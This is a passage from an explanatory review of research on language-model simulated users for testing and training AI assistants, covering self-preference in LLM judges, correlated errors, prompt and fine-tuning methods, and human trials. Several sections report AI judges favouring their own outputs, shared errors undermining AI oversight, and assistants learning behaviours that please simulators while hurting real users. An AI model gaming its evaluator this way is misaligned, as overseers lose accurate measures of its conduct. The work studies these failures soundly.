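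The runner-up isn't always the same assistant, though, and the interactions are more mixed, at −2.7 points for Claude and Gemini, 5.3 for Claude and GPT, and 15.8 for Gemini and GPT. The kinship bonus averages about three points across all three families, or roughly one task, since each task is worth 2.6 points. Even the largest interaction could be due to chance, because with so few tasks its standard error could be as high as 16 points.

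Scores depended much more on which model played the user and judge than on whether the assistant came from the same model family. The three assistants averaged 65% when Claude played both roles and 44% when GPT-5.4 did. Because Ye and colleagues changed both roles together, they can't tell whether GPT-5.4 was a less forthcoming user or a stricter judge, or which role produced any bonus for assistants from the same family.

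*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) varies only the simulated user. The assistant watches this user work in phone apps such as email and a calendar, and offers to take over tasks, such as scheduling a meeting mentioned in a message. The user accepts or rejects each offer. The experiment covered 50 scenarios with four runs each. In the table, the first figure is the success rate and the second is the share of offers the user accepted.

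| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 37.0% / 70.7% | 25.0% / 34.7% | 36.5% / 77.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5% / 79.8% | 26.0% / 49.5% | 36.5% / 80.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% / 61.6% | 13.5% / 23.9% | 11.5% / 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% / 68.0% | 26.0% / 32.9% | 44.5% / 74.6% |

The paper reports no bias towards assistants that use the same model as the simulated user, because Claude had the highest acceptance rate whichever model played the user. It also reports that the ranking of assistants was stable, although Claude scored highest on success when GPT-5-mini played the user and Gemini scored highest when Qwen did.

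Claude's consistent lead doesn't rule out a kinship effect, since the best assistant can lead with every simulator and still get an extra advantage from one in its own family. The interactions between the GPT, Claude and Qwen families are all negative for success (−7.5, −8.0 and −12.5 points) and all positive for acceptance (5.7, 8.5 and 22.0). Simulated users accepted more offers than expected from related assistants, and fewer of the tasks succeeded than expected. This matches the invented example of the missed flight time, where a related user is easier to please and worse at preventing failures.

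The users' differing strictness is a simpler explanation for at least some of this. Qwen accepted about three quarters of the offers from every assistant, while Claude was stricter and its acceptance rates varied more between assistants. Replacing a lenient user with a strict one favors whichever assistant makes better offers, whether or not it shares the user's model family. Gemini belongs to none of the three families, yet its acceptance rate was 1.8 points below the Qwen assistant's with Qwen as the user and 9.0 points above it with Claude as the user. The interaction formula assumes that a more lenient user raises every assistant's acceptance rate by the same amount, which was not true of these users.

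### What happens when models judge their own text

Research on language models as judges also suggests that they prefer familiar prose. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles. The models favoured their own summaries over those by people and other models, and GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion.

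A model may prefer its own text without recognising it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the dispute over why models prefer their own text, including the explanation that LLM judges favour text they can easily predict. If so, a simulator could favour any assistant with a similar style, including one from another developer.

A judge's preference for its own answers may also be justified, since a strong model's answers are often better. Later studies therefore looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) points out that even then, a judge may choose its own bad answer by guessing, because a judge that couldn't answer a question will also struggle to evaluate answers to it.

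One study tested whether judges prefer their own answers by replacing a judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. On one set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answer an average probability of 39.1% of being the better one, only 6.8 points more than it gave another model's worse answer. Across the study's repetitions of four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some self-preference remained, including 11.9 points for Qwen 2.5 32B on the same general requests.

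Judges can favour their own model's work even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then checked the answers by running the programs. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failing programs by the rate for unrelated models' failing programs. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. GPT-5's ratio was 20, though it judged 97% of all cases correctly, so it rarely made such errors with other models' programs. Most other judges had ratios between 1 and 2.2, and they also tended to favour models from their own family.

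When a judge passes a faulty program that it wrote, it may be missing the bug for the same reason it introduced it, which is the second mechanism. A preference for familiar prose is an unlikely explanation. But the effect varies a lot between models. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54 and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, meaning Llama 4 Maverick judged its own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

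### Shared mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and related models do so more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size did so more often. Two Llama models, one built from a closely related version of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

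Accurate models also shared more errors than less accurate ones, even when they had different developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a similarity measure that adjusts for the models' accuracy. They also found that models judging other models gave higher scores to those that made similar mistakes to their own, which links shared errors to favouritism.

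These results may not carry over to simulated users. A judge compares finished answers, while a simulated customer pursues a goal and sees only one assistant. The customer also has private information, which can help it catch errors without knowing anything about airlines. If the instruction says that Mia Li has three bags and the assistant books two, the simulator only has to compare the numbers. The customer cannot see other errors, such as a wrong payment method in the database, whichever model plays the part. Playing a role may also change the simulator's style so much that it no longer resembles the assistant's.

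The results are more likely to carry over when the user has to judge whether the assistant is right. A simulated student who shares the tutor's misconception about fractions will accept a wrong explanation, and a simulated programmer may approve a bug that it would have written itself. Real students and programmers also miss errors, but probably different ones. Using the same model family is therefore a bigger risk in tutoring, programming and medical advice than in tasks like exchanging a lamp.

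### A simulator from another family

Using a simulator from a different model family removes its closest similarities to the assistant and has few drawbacks. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation and keeping it out of the systems under test. It also warns that some bias may remain, because different developers train on overlapping data. They may also use similar methods, or train one model on another's output.

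Knowing who developed two models isn't a reliable way to tell whether they are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them. A benchmark that counted them as separate families would have gained almost nothing from using both. Measuring how often two models make the same mistakes on the relevant kind of task would be a better test of independence than comparing their developers.

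Simulators from different model families can still make the same errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Replacing one model with another would not have removed this shared error, and agreement among the models did not reveal it. Answering a survey is a different task from holding a conversation, so the share may be higher or lower for simulated customers.

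Shared error does less harm in comparisons. About two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so that portion cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Similarly, if simulators overrate every assistant by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. But the error won't cancel if every simulator overrates one style, such as long, polite answers, and only some of the assistants write that way.

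The usual checks on simulators may miss such favouritism. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately built ten faults into simulated users, including this favouritism and a tendency to approve broken work, and tested whether four sets of measures could detect them. All four missed the favouritism. Three detected five or six of the faults, and the one from the τ-bench study detected none. Their own set detected all ten. It includes a check on whether simulated users rank assistants in the same order as a trusted reference, which has to come from people if the results are used to make claims about people.

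## Can better prompts or training on human conversations make simulators more faithful?

Prompts can change a simulator's individual habits, such as how polite it is, but they haven't reliably made it behave more like a person or predict an assistant's success more accurately. Training on people's messages does more, and even small trained simulators can write messages that judges can't tell from real ones. In two settings, web search and exam questions, training also improved estimates of how well people would do. Nobody has yet shown the same for customer service, where the trained simulators tested so far struggle with detailed instructions.

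### Why assistant training works against the role

Developers first train a base model to continue text of every kind, then train it further to be an assistant. This second stage rewards answers that are clear, complete and agreeable. Real users often write messages with none of these qualities, so a role-playing simulator has to write in a way that its training discouraged.

Agreeableness is a problem in a simulated user because users are supposed to steer the conversation. Naous and colleagues tested whether simulated users would stick to their question when the assistant changed the subject. In one example, the user asked who sang "I'm a Nut", and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and suggested exploring unusual musical instruments instead. A person who wanted the answer would probably ask again, but GPT-4o, playing the user, dropped its question in 29% of such cases.

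If assistant training is the problem, better assistants might make worse simulators. Naous and colleagues report this pattern, but it is weaker overall than they suggest. When the assistant asked the simulated user to answer the user's own question, GPT-4o-mini stayed in its role 80% of the time and the stronger GPT-4o only 39%. They write that the larger model won only one of six tests in a pair of Llama models and two of six in the GPT-4o pair. Their table shows it winning three of six in both pairs, though some of the margins are tiny. So a better assistant isn't reliably a better or worse simulator.

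Naous and colleagues provide stronger evidence by training the same kind of simulator from two starting points. An AI-text detector gave messages from the simulator that started as a base model an average score of 80 out of 100 for being human, compared with 57 for the one that started as the assistant version. Assistant training had left traces that further training on users' messages didn't remove.

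A base model still needs further training to simulate users well, though. Before any training on users' messages, the base version of Llama 3 8B predicted real messages slightly worse than the assistant version did, with a perplexity of 40.9 against 36.3. Ivey and colleagues similarly found that models without assistant training were no better at imitating people's style.

### What a better prompt can change

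The obvious remedy is to tell the simulator what it is doing wrong. As described earlier, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back, and compared it with the standard prompt on 50 τ-bench tasks:

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
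| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Error-reaction score (higher is closer to people) | – | 73.6 | 50.1 |
| ECE (lower is better) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index (USI) | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt closed about half the gap in politeness and front-loading, but the simulator used even more dashes and its overall score fell. A lower error-reaction score and a higher ECE account for most or all of that fall.

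One likely reason is that the prompt named behaviours without specifying how often people show them. The model was told to express uncertainty but not how much, and it expressed too much. Developers could adjust the wording until each behaviour was as frequent as it is in people, but a change that fixes one behaviour may make another less accurate. Zhou and colleagues point out that one small experiment doesn't show that prompting can't work.

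Seshadri and colleagues tried a narrower change. They told GPT-4o to use polite phrases at most once or twice in a conversation. In a separate experiment they gave the simulator a name and a city, for example "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India." They then recalculated the ECE for each group of participants:

| Participants | Their messages with a polite phrase | ECE, standard prompt | ECE, less polite | ECE, name and city |
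| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American English | 19.1% | 11.7 | 14.1 | – |
| African American Vernacular English | 19.7% | 20.3 | 15.4 | – |
| India | 20.1% | 18.9 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Kenya | 21.4% | 15.6 | 11.4 | 24.2 |
| Nigeria | 18.7% | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Limiting the simulator's politeness reduced the error for three of the five groups and nearly closed the gap between the two American groups. Seshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that prompts can partly correct a simulator. But the five groups were about equally polite, and all much less polite than the standard simulator, which used polite phrases in 39% of its messages. If more realistic politeness had caused the improvement, the error should have fallen for every group.

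A simpler explanation for the American results is that the new prompt lowered the simulated success rate from 50% to 46.7%, which is closer to the 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English but further from the 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English. Chance may also have played a large part, since many of the 18 tasks would probably have changed difficulty level if the researchers had just rerun the original prompt.

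The name and city had equally uneven effects. The error fell by 7.9 points for India and rose by 8.6 for Kenya. The improvement for India is hard to interpret because the simulated success rate rose to 55.6%, further from the Indian participants' 46.2%. A developer who used such prompts to represent more countries could unknowingly make the test worse for some of them.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested how faithful prompts could make a simulator in conversational search. They tried a one-line instruction to write about 12 words and skip pleasantries, and they also gave the simulator short messages from real users as examples. In a third approach, a program repeatedly proposed changes to the prompt and kept each one only if the results on a separate set of conversations got no worse.

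All these methods shortened the messages. The automatic search cut the average from 37.5 words to 11.0, close to the human average of 12.8. But it also raised the share of polite messages from 21% to 39%, further from the human share of 12%.

They then trained classifiers to tell real messages from simulated ones and measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No prompt brought the AUC below about 0.85. With real examples in the prompt, the simulator matched the average length of people's messages almost exactly, but a classifier still reached an AUC of 0.94.

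Examples seem to help more in other settings. In the clothes-shopping study by Meshi and colleagues, adding human conversations to the prompt made the simulator more like people, and reproduced the length of their conversations better than fine-tuning did. Those examples were whole conversations, so they included when people gave up, which a handful of short search messages can't show.

### Training a model on the user's side

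Developers normally train an assistant to predict the assistant's next message in a conversation. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8B to predict the user's next message instead.

Suppose a person sends two messages and leaves after the second answer. That conversation provides three training examples. The first gives the model only a summary of the person's goal and trains it to write the opening message. The second gives it the goal and the first exchange and trains it to write the follow-up. The third gives it the whole conversation and trains it to produce a marker that means the user has left. This last example teaches the model when to end a conversation, which role-playing simulators are bad at.

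The conversations came from WildChat. Many were near-copies made from templates, one of which appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations. Removing the near-copies left 384,336 English conversations, of which 343,951 were used for training. The researchers kept all of a user's conversations in the same split, so the model was tested on users who were not in its training data. Training took four graphics processors about nine and a half days, a small amount of computing by the standards of AI development.

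GPT-4o wrote the goal summaries. One person had asked whether a particular allergy drug causes weight gain, whether antihistamines in general do, and how much weight they could lose by giving up sugar for 40 days. GPT-4o summarized this only as wanting information about losing weight and the effect of certain drugs on weight. Naous and colleagues left out the details on purpose, because the simulator would have repeated a complete goal, and without any goal researchers couldn't have directed it towards a task.

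The resulting simulator did well on its makers' tests, described earlier, of wording, ending conversations and keeping to its role. UserLM-8B also beat a one-billion-parameter version on all six tests, whereas larger role-playing models did not consistently beat smaller ones. This suggests that a larger model helps once the training target is right.

### A more realistic user, or an incomplete request?

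GPT-4o's success rate as an assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8B replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, and Naous and colleagues took this as a sign of realism. But the assistant could also have failed because UserLM-8B left out facts that any assistant would need.

The separate results for the two kinds of task help to tell these explanations apart. The tasks were 65 maths and programming problems from the collection that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces, with ten conversations for each:

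| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8B as user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths: assistant succeeds | 85% | 46% |
| Maths: pieces of information given | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Programming: assistant succeeds | 70% | 63% |
| Programming: pieces of information given | 79.1% | 76.6% |

Judging from the averages, maths made up about three tenths of the tasks but caused roughly 12 of the 17 points lost. Every piece of information in the maths problems was needed to solve them, and UserLM-8B left out almost a quarter of these pieces. If a user never mentions that some of Jay's snowballs melt, the assistant can't work out when he will have 60. UserLM-8B also added something new in 40% of the maths conversations, which could change the problem and make the expected answer wrong.

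People leave things out too, but a person who needs the answer will usually supply a missing fact when the assistant asks, or notice that the answer doesn't account for it.

The researchers' own rules also contributed to the problem. UserLM-8B's unfiltered messages weren't good enough for the experiment, so the researchers discarded any message that was longer than 25 words, shorter than three, or an exact repeat. They set the upper limit because longer messages tended to reveal the whole problem, so the way the model spread out its information was partly their choice. They also stopped the model from ending conversations, though this was one of its most human habits.

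The seven-point fall in programming is better evidence of realism, because both simulators gave about the same amount of information there. The assistant may have struggled with UserLM-8B's less direct wording, or with its extra demands, such as not using certain built-in functions. But only a comparison with people on the same tasks could show whether 63% or 70% is closer to the assistant's score with real users.

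### Training on what the user thinks

Imitating a person's exact words is a flawed goal because the same person could have expressed the same thought in many other ways. Someone who opposes a policy might write "bad idea" or "well, what a promising start". A model trained to predict the words may learn the sarcastic tone without learning that the person opposes the policy. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained by imitation copied users' tone but often expressed the opposite opinion.

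They trained their own simulator to work out a user's state of mind before writing, by describing the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating. For a news story about a wildfire, it might produce "empathy toward victims" as the emotion and disagreement with the government as the stance.

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. In some attempts, the simulator describes one aspect of the user's state, and a language model judges how well the description fits what the real person wrote. In others, the simulator writes a whole reply, and the judge scores how closely its content matches that of the real reply.

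Scoring the aspects separately gives the simulator clearer feedback. With a single overall score, a reply with the right emotion and the wrong stance could score the same as one with the right stance and the wrong emotion, so the score wouldn't indicate which aspect to change.

Wu and colleagues tested this on six collections of real writing, including news comments, book reviews and chats with AI assistants. Their simulator scored an average of 13.2 out of 100 for matching the real replies, compared with 10.4 for the best alternative they trained with the same kind of judge. On the chats with assistants, which matter most here, it scored 6.08, compared with 5.83 for a simulator trained without the six aspects and 2.47 for UserLM. The six aspects therefore hardly helped with chats. All the scores are low because it is so hard to predict what a particular stranger will write next. A plausible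 message can still differ from the one the person sent, so UserLM's score doesn't mean that its messages were unrealistic.

In another test, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with replies from three simulators, each of which had been given a description of that person. Participants judged the new simulator's reply most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for the one trained without the six aspects. The improvement is modest, and the test covered single opinions on Reddit rather than conversations with an assistant. HumanLM-opinion, the version trained on such opinions, came last on the USI.

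These states may also not be accurate, because the judge infers them from the person's writing. In the clothes-shopping study, a language model's ratings of frustration agreed only weakly with what the shoppers reported. A simulator trained on such guesses may learn the emotions that people's messages suggest and miss the ones that make them give up.

### Training to pass as the user

Another way round the problem of exact words is to reward any reply that the person could have written. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* calls its version Turing-RL. It uses the seven-point comparison of a real and a simulated reply, described earlier, to train the simulator as well as to test it. The judge's score, s, runs from 1 if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's own to 7 if the simulated one does, and the simulator's reward is:

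r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, meaning that the judge can't choose, earns 0.5. A score of 5 earns 0.67, and higher scores earn no more. The reward has this limit because, in early tests, simulators learned to seem far more human to the judge than real people did. A 5 still earns more than a 4, so the reward slightly favors simulators that seem more human than real people.

The paper compared three versions of an eight-billion-parameter model. The first learned only by imitating real replies. The other two then had reinforcement learning, one with a reward for matching the content of the real reply and one with the Turing reward. In the main human test, 360 people saw a user's history and two replies and picked the one they thought was real. The table shows how often they picked the simulated reply:

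| Training | Chats with assistants | Reddit discussions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then content reward | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The target for a simulator is 50%, and on chats imitation alone was already within a point of it. The paper treats the 57% as the best result for chats because it is the highest, but with a margin of error of five points, that simulator was probably slightly too convincing. On Reddit, by contrast, either reward clearly improved on imitation.

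Scores from different tests of this kind can't be compared directly. If another simulator scored 48% with a different judge and different conversations, it wouldn't necessarily be closer to people than the one that scored 57% here.

Tests like these are also easier than simulating a user for a whole conversation. In Turing-RL's test, the simulator added one reply to a real conversation, so it never had to continue from its own earlier mistakes. The test also had no task like those in τ-bench, where a reply can sound human and still give the wrong order number.

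### Does training improve the estimates?

A more human-sounding simulator is useful for evaluation only if it also better predicts how an assistant will do with people. Zerhoudi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that it can. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on real users' messages from the search conversations, then added four rounds of self-improvement. In each round, the simulator wrote several versions of each message, a classifier picked the ones that looked most human, and the simulator trained on those. The researchers then updated the classifier for the next round.

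The first step, ordinary training on human messages, lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.45, so the classifier could no longer tell the simulator from people. The self-improvement rounds that followed made no clear difference, with the AUC between 0.42 and 0.50.

The trained simulator also gave much more accurate estimates. On the harder collection, the default simulator overestimated the search system's score by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the trained simulator overestimated it by 0.014, which could be chance. Where people's queries found nothing relevant, the default simulator's queries found something 57% of the time and the trained simulator's 14%. The system scored 0.02 with people's queries, 0.03 with the trained simulator's and about 0.15 with the default simulator's. A developer who required a score of at least 0.05 before launching the system would therefore have rejected it using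 people's queries or the trained simulator's, but approved it using the default simulator's.

Three people who read whole conversations got 28 to 30 of 30 right when judging the default simulator, but only 4 to 11 right with the trained one. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that people can't tell the trained simulator from a real user. But guessing would give about 15 right, and a score of 4 is far too low to be chance. At least one reader could apparently see a difference but took the simulator for the human. The trained simulator also used a narrower range of word combinations than people did.

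The competition organisers wrote both the training messages and the human messages used for comparison, so the simulator may have learned their way of writing and might predict results less accurately for ordinary searchers.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) trained a simulator to predict people's results more directly. They had people answer exam-style questions with a chatbot's help, then trained the simulator on some of these conversations. On questions it hadn't seen, training raised the correlation between simulated and human accuracy by more than 0.2. The simulator became better at predicting which questions people would find hard even with help, which the simulated patients in the medical study by Bean and colleagues largely failed to do. Even with a higher correlation, though, a simulator may still get the overall success rate wrong.

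Customer-service simulators need to imitate human habits and follow instructions closely. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised models, but none had been trained on conversations in which people carried out τ-bench's detailed tasks, so the models' poor results don't show that such training would fail. The researchers kept their own human conversations out of training because they needed them as the standard for comparison. They recommend collecting a separate set of conversations for training, then testing the simulator with different people and tasks. Otherwise it could score well by memorising how a particular participant handled a task.

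## Do assistants trained against simulated users get better for people?

Sometimes they do, but an improvement with simulated users doesn't guarantee one with people. In a trial with 283 people, training against a fine-tuned simulator improved the assistant moderately, while training against a role-playing one brought no detectable improvement. An earlier trial with 201 people found an improvement after training with a role-playing simulator, but its results were less certain, and other parts of the training may have caused the improvement.

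### How training magnifies a simulator's errors

Reinforcement learning encourages whatever earns a high reward, so if a simulator reacts to something more favourably than people do, the assistant will learn to do it more often.

Suppose an assistant writes very long replies in 10% of conversations. These replies raise its success rate from 60% to 70% with simulated users, who read every word, but lower it from 60% to 50% with people, who skim and miss things. Before training, the assistant succeeds with 61% of simulated users and 59% of people. If training teaches it to write long replies every time, it will succeed with 70% of simulated users and 50% of people. The assistant has become worse for people, and the simulator's error has grown from two points to 20, even though the simulator is as realistic as before.

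Some simulator errors are harmless in training. If a simulator overrates every response by the same amount, the assistant still learns the same thing. A simulator can also write unlike any real person and still teach a useful habit, such as asking about missing details. So resemblance to people isn't enough to judge whether a simulator is good for training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging simulators by how well the assistants trained with them do with real people.

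### One assistant, four simulators

They started with a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, and trained a separate copy of it against each of four simulators, all based on the larger Qwen2.5-14B:

- The first was a role-playing simulator with a short summary of the user's goal. Its prompt told it to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes.
- The second had the same prompt, but each conversation opened with a message that a real person had written.
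- The third also had real opening messages, and played users with randomly chosen personas, such as someone impatient or a careless typist.
- The fourth was fine-tuned on people's messages from WildChat, much like UserLM-8B, and also had real opening messages.

Each training conversation had up to five user messages. Two other language models scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average was its reward. These judges could see the user's goal, which was hidden from the assistant. The assistant had five conversations from each starting point and learned to favour what it had done in the higher-scoring ones. One training run took about 100,000 simulated conversations, far more than researchers could collect from people.

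### The trial with 283 people

The participants, recruited through Prolific, each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an assistant's help. They chose a topic from a list and answered questions about what they wanted to say. They then sent at least five messages. After each message, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, picked the better one and explained why. The conversation continued from the reply they picked.

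The trial compared three assistants: the original, the one trained with the first role-playing simulator, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The win rate is the share of comparisons an assistant won, with a tie counting as half a win:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
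| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

A win rate of 50% means people had no overall preference. At 58.1%, the trained assistant won about 58 comparisons for every 42 it lost, so people still often preferred the original. The interval for the role-playing simulator includes 50%, so training against it might have made the assistant slightly worse or improved its win rate by up to five points. The other two intervals lie above 50%, so those results are unlikely to be due to chance.

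Each comparison uses at least 450 choices, but choices by the same person tend to be similar. Suh and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole conversations when they calculated the intervals. But the intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs, since the researchers trained only one copy of this assistant with each simulator. Chance is unlikely to explain the results, because the simulators ranked in the same order on an automatic benchmark when the researchers repeated the training with an even smaller assistant.

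Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found its writing too long or too literary. They liked the thorough, tidy drafts from the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, but often found that it was stiff and used too many bullet points.

The trial included only the simplest role-playing simulator, which wrote its own opening messages, whereas the fine-tuned simulator used real ones. Some of the difference between the two assistants may therefore come from the opening messages rather than the fine-tuning.

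### Personas, size and subject

WildBench, an automatic benchmark, helps to separate the two. It contains 1,024 real conversations from WildChat's users. The assistant writes the next reply in each, and three language models that played no part in the training check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate over the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
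| None (the original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned, real openings | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator is 7.9 points ahead of the one trained with the simplest role-playing simulator. Real openings account for 3.0 of those points, and the simulators' later messages account for the other 4.9. If the split is the same for people, more than a third of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage in the trial came from its openings.

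Personas added little. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% (±2.8 points) of comparisons against the one trained on real openings alone, and lost 58.5% against the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

These results may favour the fine-tuned simulator, because its training messages and the benchmark's conversations both came from WildChat. The trial is better evidence that the advantage extends to other people, because its participants did not come from WildChat.

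Suh and colleagues also varied the size of the simulator. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. For the simulator that role-played personas, they replaced Qwen2.5-14B with two models from the newer Qwen3 series. Assistants trained with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model met 57.5% of the requirements and those trained with the 32-billion-parameter one met 59.2%, compared with 57.7% for the original simulator.

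They conclude that a larger simulator helps only if it is fine-tuned, but size seems to help role-playing simulators too, though less. The assistant trained with the larger Qwen3 simulator won 53.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the smaller, and the 2.7-point margin of error just excludes 50%. The equivalent figure for the fine-tuned simulators was 56.8%. Even the largest role-playing simulator was worse for training than a fine-tuned simulator less than half its size.

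The gains depended more on the subject. Training against the fine-tuned simulator instead of the simplest role-playing one improved creative writing by 12.9 points and editing by 10.2, but made no significant difference to maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mainly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem. The reward also did little to improve that ability, since the judges had no answer key and didn't run any code.

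The benchmark may miss a benefit in coding, though, because the assistant replies only once. An assistant that has learned to ask about a missing detail gets no chance to use the answer. The trial with people can't show whether this benefit exists, because it covered only writing, where the benchmark showed some of the largest differences.

All the assistants and all but two of the simulators came from Qwen2.5 models, and the other two simulators came from Qwen3, so it is unclear whether the results hold for other model families. Fine-tuning the simulator may have helped partly by making it less similar to the assistant. Training an assistant against a role-playing simulator from another developer would test this. The assistants were also far smaller than current leading models, which may have less to learn from simulated users.

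### Using the human conversations directly

Fine-tuning a simulator requires a large collection of human conversations, which developers could use to train the assistant without a simulator. Suh and colleagues also tried this. They gave the assistant a real conversation up to some point and rewarded it only for its next reply.

The resulting assistant met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements, almost the same as the 61.5% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and it beat every assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 role-playing simulators. This method has an advantage on WildBench because the test has the same format as the training. In whole conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100.

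People did not compare the two with each other. So far, the only evidence for simulation over using the same conversations directly is a small advantage with other simulated users.

### Testing with a simulator the assistant hasn't met

A developer can test an assistant with a different simulator to look for signs that it has merely adapted to the one used in training. The scores below are the judges' ratings, from 0 to 100. The last simulator was fine-tuned on a later set of conversations, mostly with newer chatbots, and was not used in the training.

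| Simulator used in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants score equally well with the role-playing simulator, both 20 points above the original assistant, but their scores differ by about ten points with the other simulators. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also does well with the role-playing one, even though it wasn't trained with that simulator.

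Long conversations make the check more informative. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the role-playing simulator and real openings. The gap between the two assistants widened over later messages when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but stayed about the same when the role-playing simulator did.

The check costs far less than a human trial, and it correctly showed which training was better. But it suggested that training with the role-playing simulator had improved the assistant by 12 points, when people found no detectable improvement. One likely reason is that the check changed the simulated user but kept the two judges used in training, so the assistant could have learned to write what those judges like. On WildBench, which uses different judges, the share of requirements the assistant met was only 2.5 points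 higher than the original assistant's. A developer using this check should therefore change the judge as well as the simulator.

Measures of how closely a simulator resembled people predicted its value for training less reliably. Suh and colleagues compared nine such measures with how much each simulator had improved its assistant on WildBench. Simulators generally improved their assistants more if they were closer to people in the meaning of their messages, the spread of message lengths and the point at which they stopped. Similarity in average word length or capitalisation was not related to improvement.

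### An earlier success with a role-playing simulator

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) report the more favourable trial in *CollabLLM*. They wanted an assistant that asks about unclear requests instead of guessing. Ordinary training often discourages such questions, because a question looks less helpful than an answer to judges who see only one reply.

Their method rewards a reply for what happens next. The assistant proposes a reply, then continues the conversation with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini. The program does this three times for each reply, looking up to two exchanges ahead, and averages the scores of the resulting conversations:

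Reward for a reply = average of R over the simulated continuations

R = task success + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1)

The measure of task success varies by task, for example whether the final code passes its tests. Interactivity is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engages with the user. The last term penalises long conversations. For documents λ is 0.0001, so every thousand tokens subtracts 0.1 points.

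In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original assistant also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for, and its final code is wrong. The trained assistant first asks what the user wants. The question doesn't complete the task, so a reward for immediate task success would be zero. The new reward is high because the user's answer leads to correct code within the next exchanges.

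Wu and colleagues trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In simulation, one version solved 16.5% of maths problems, up from 11.0%, and its interactivity score for documents rose from 46 to 92 out of 100.

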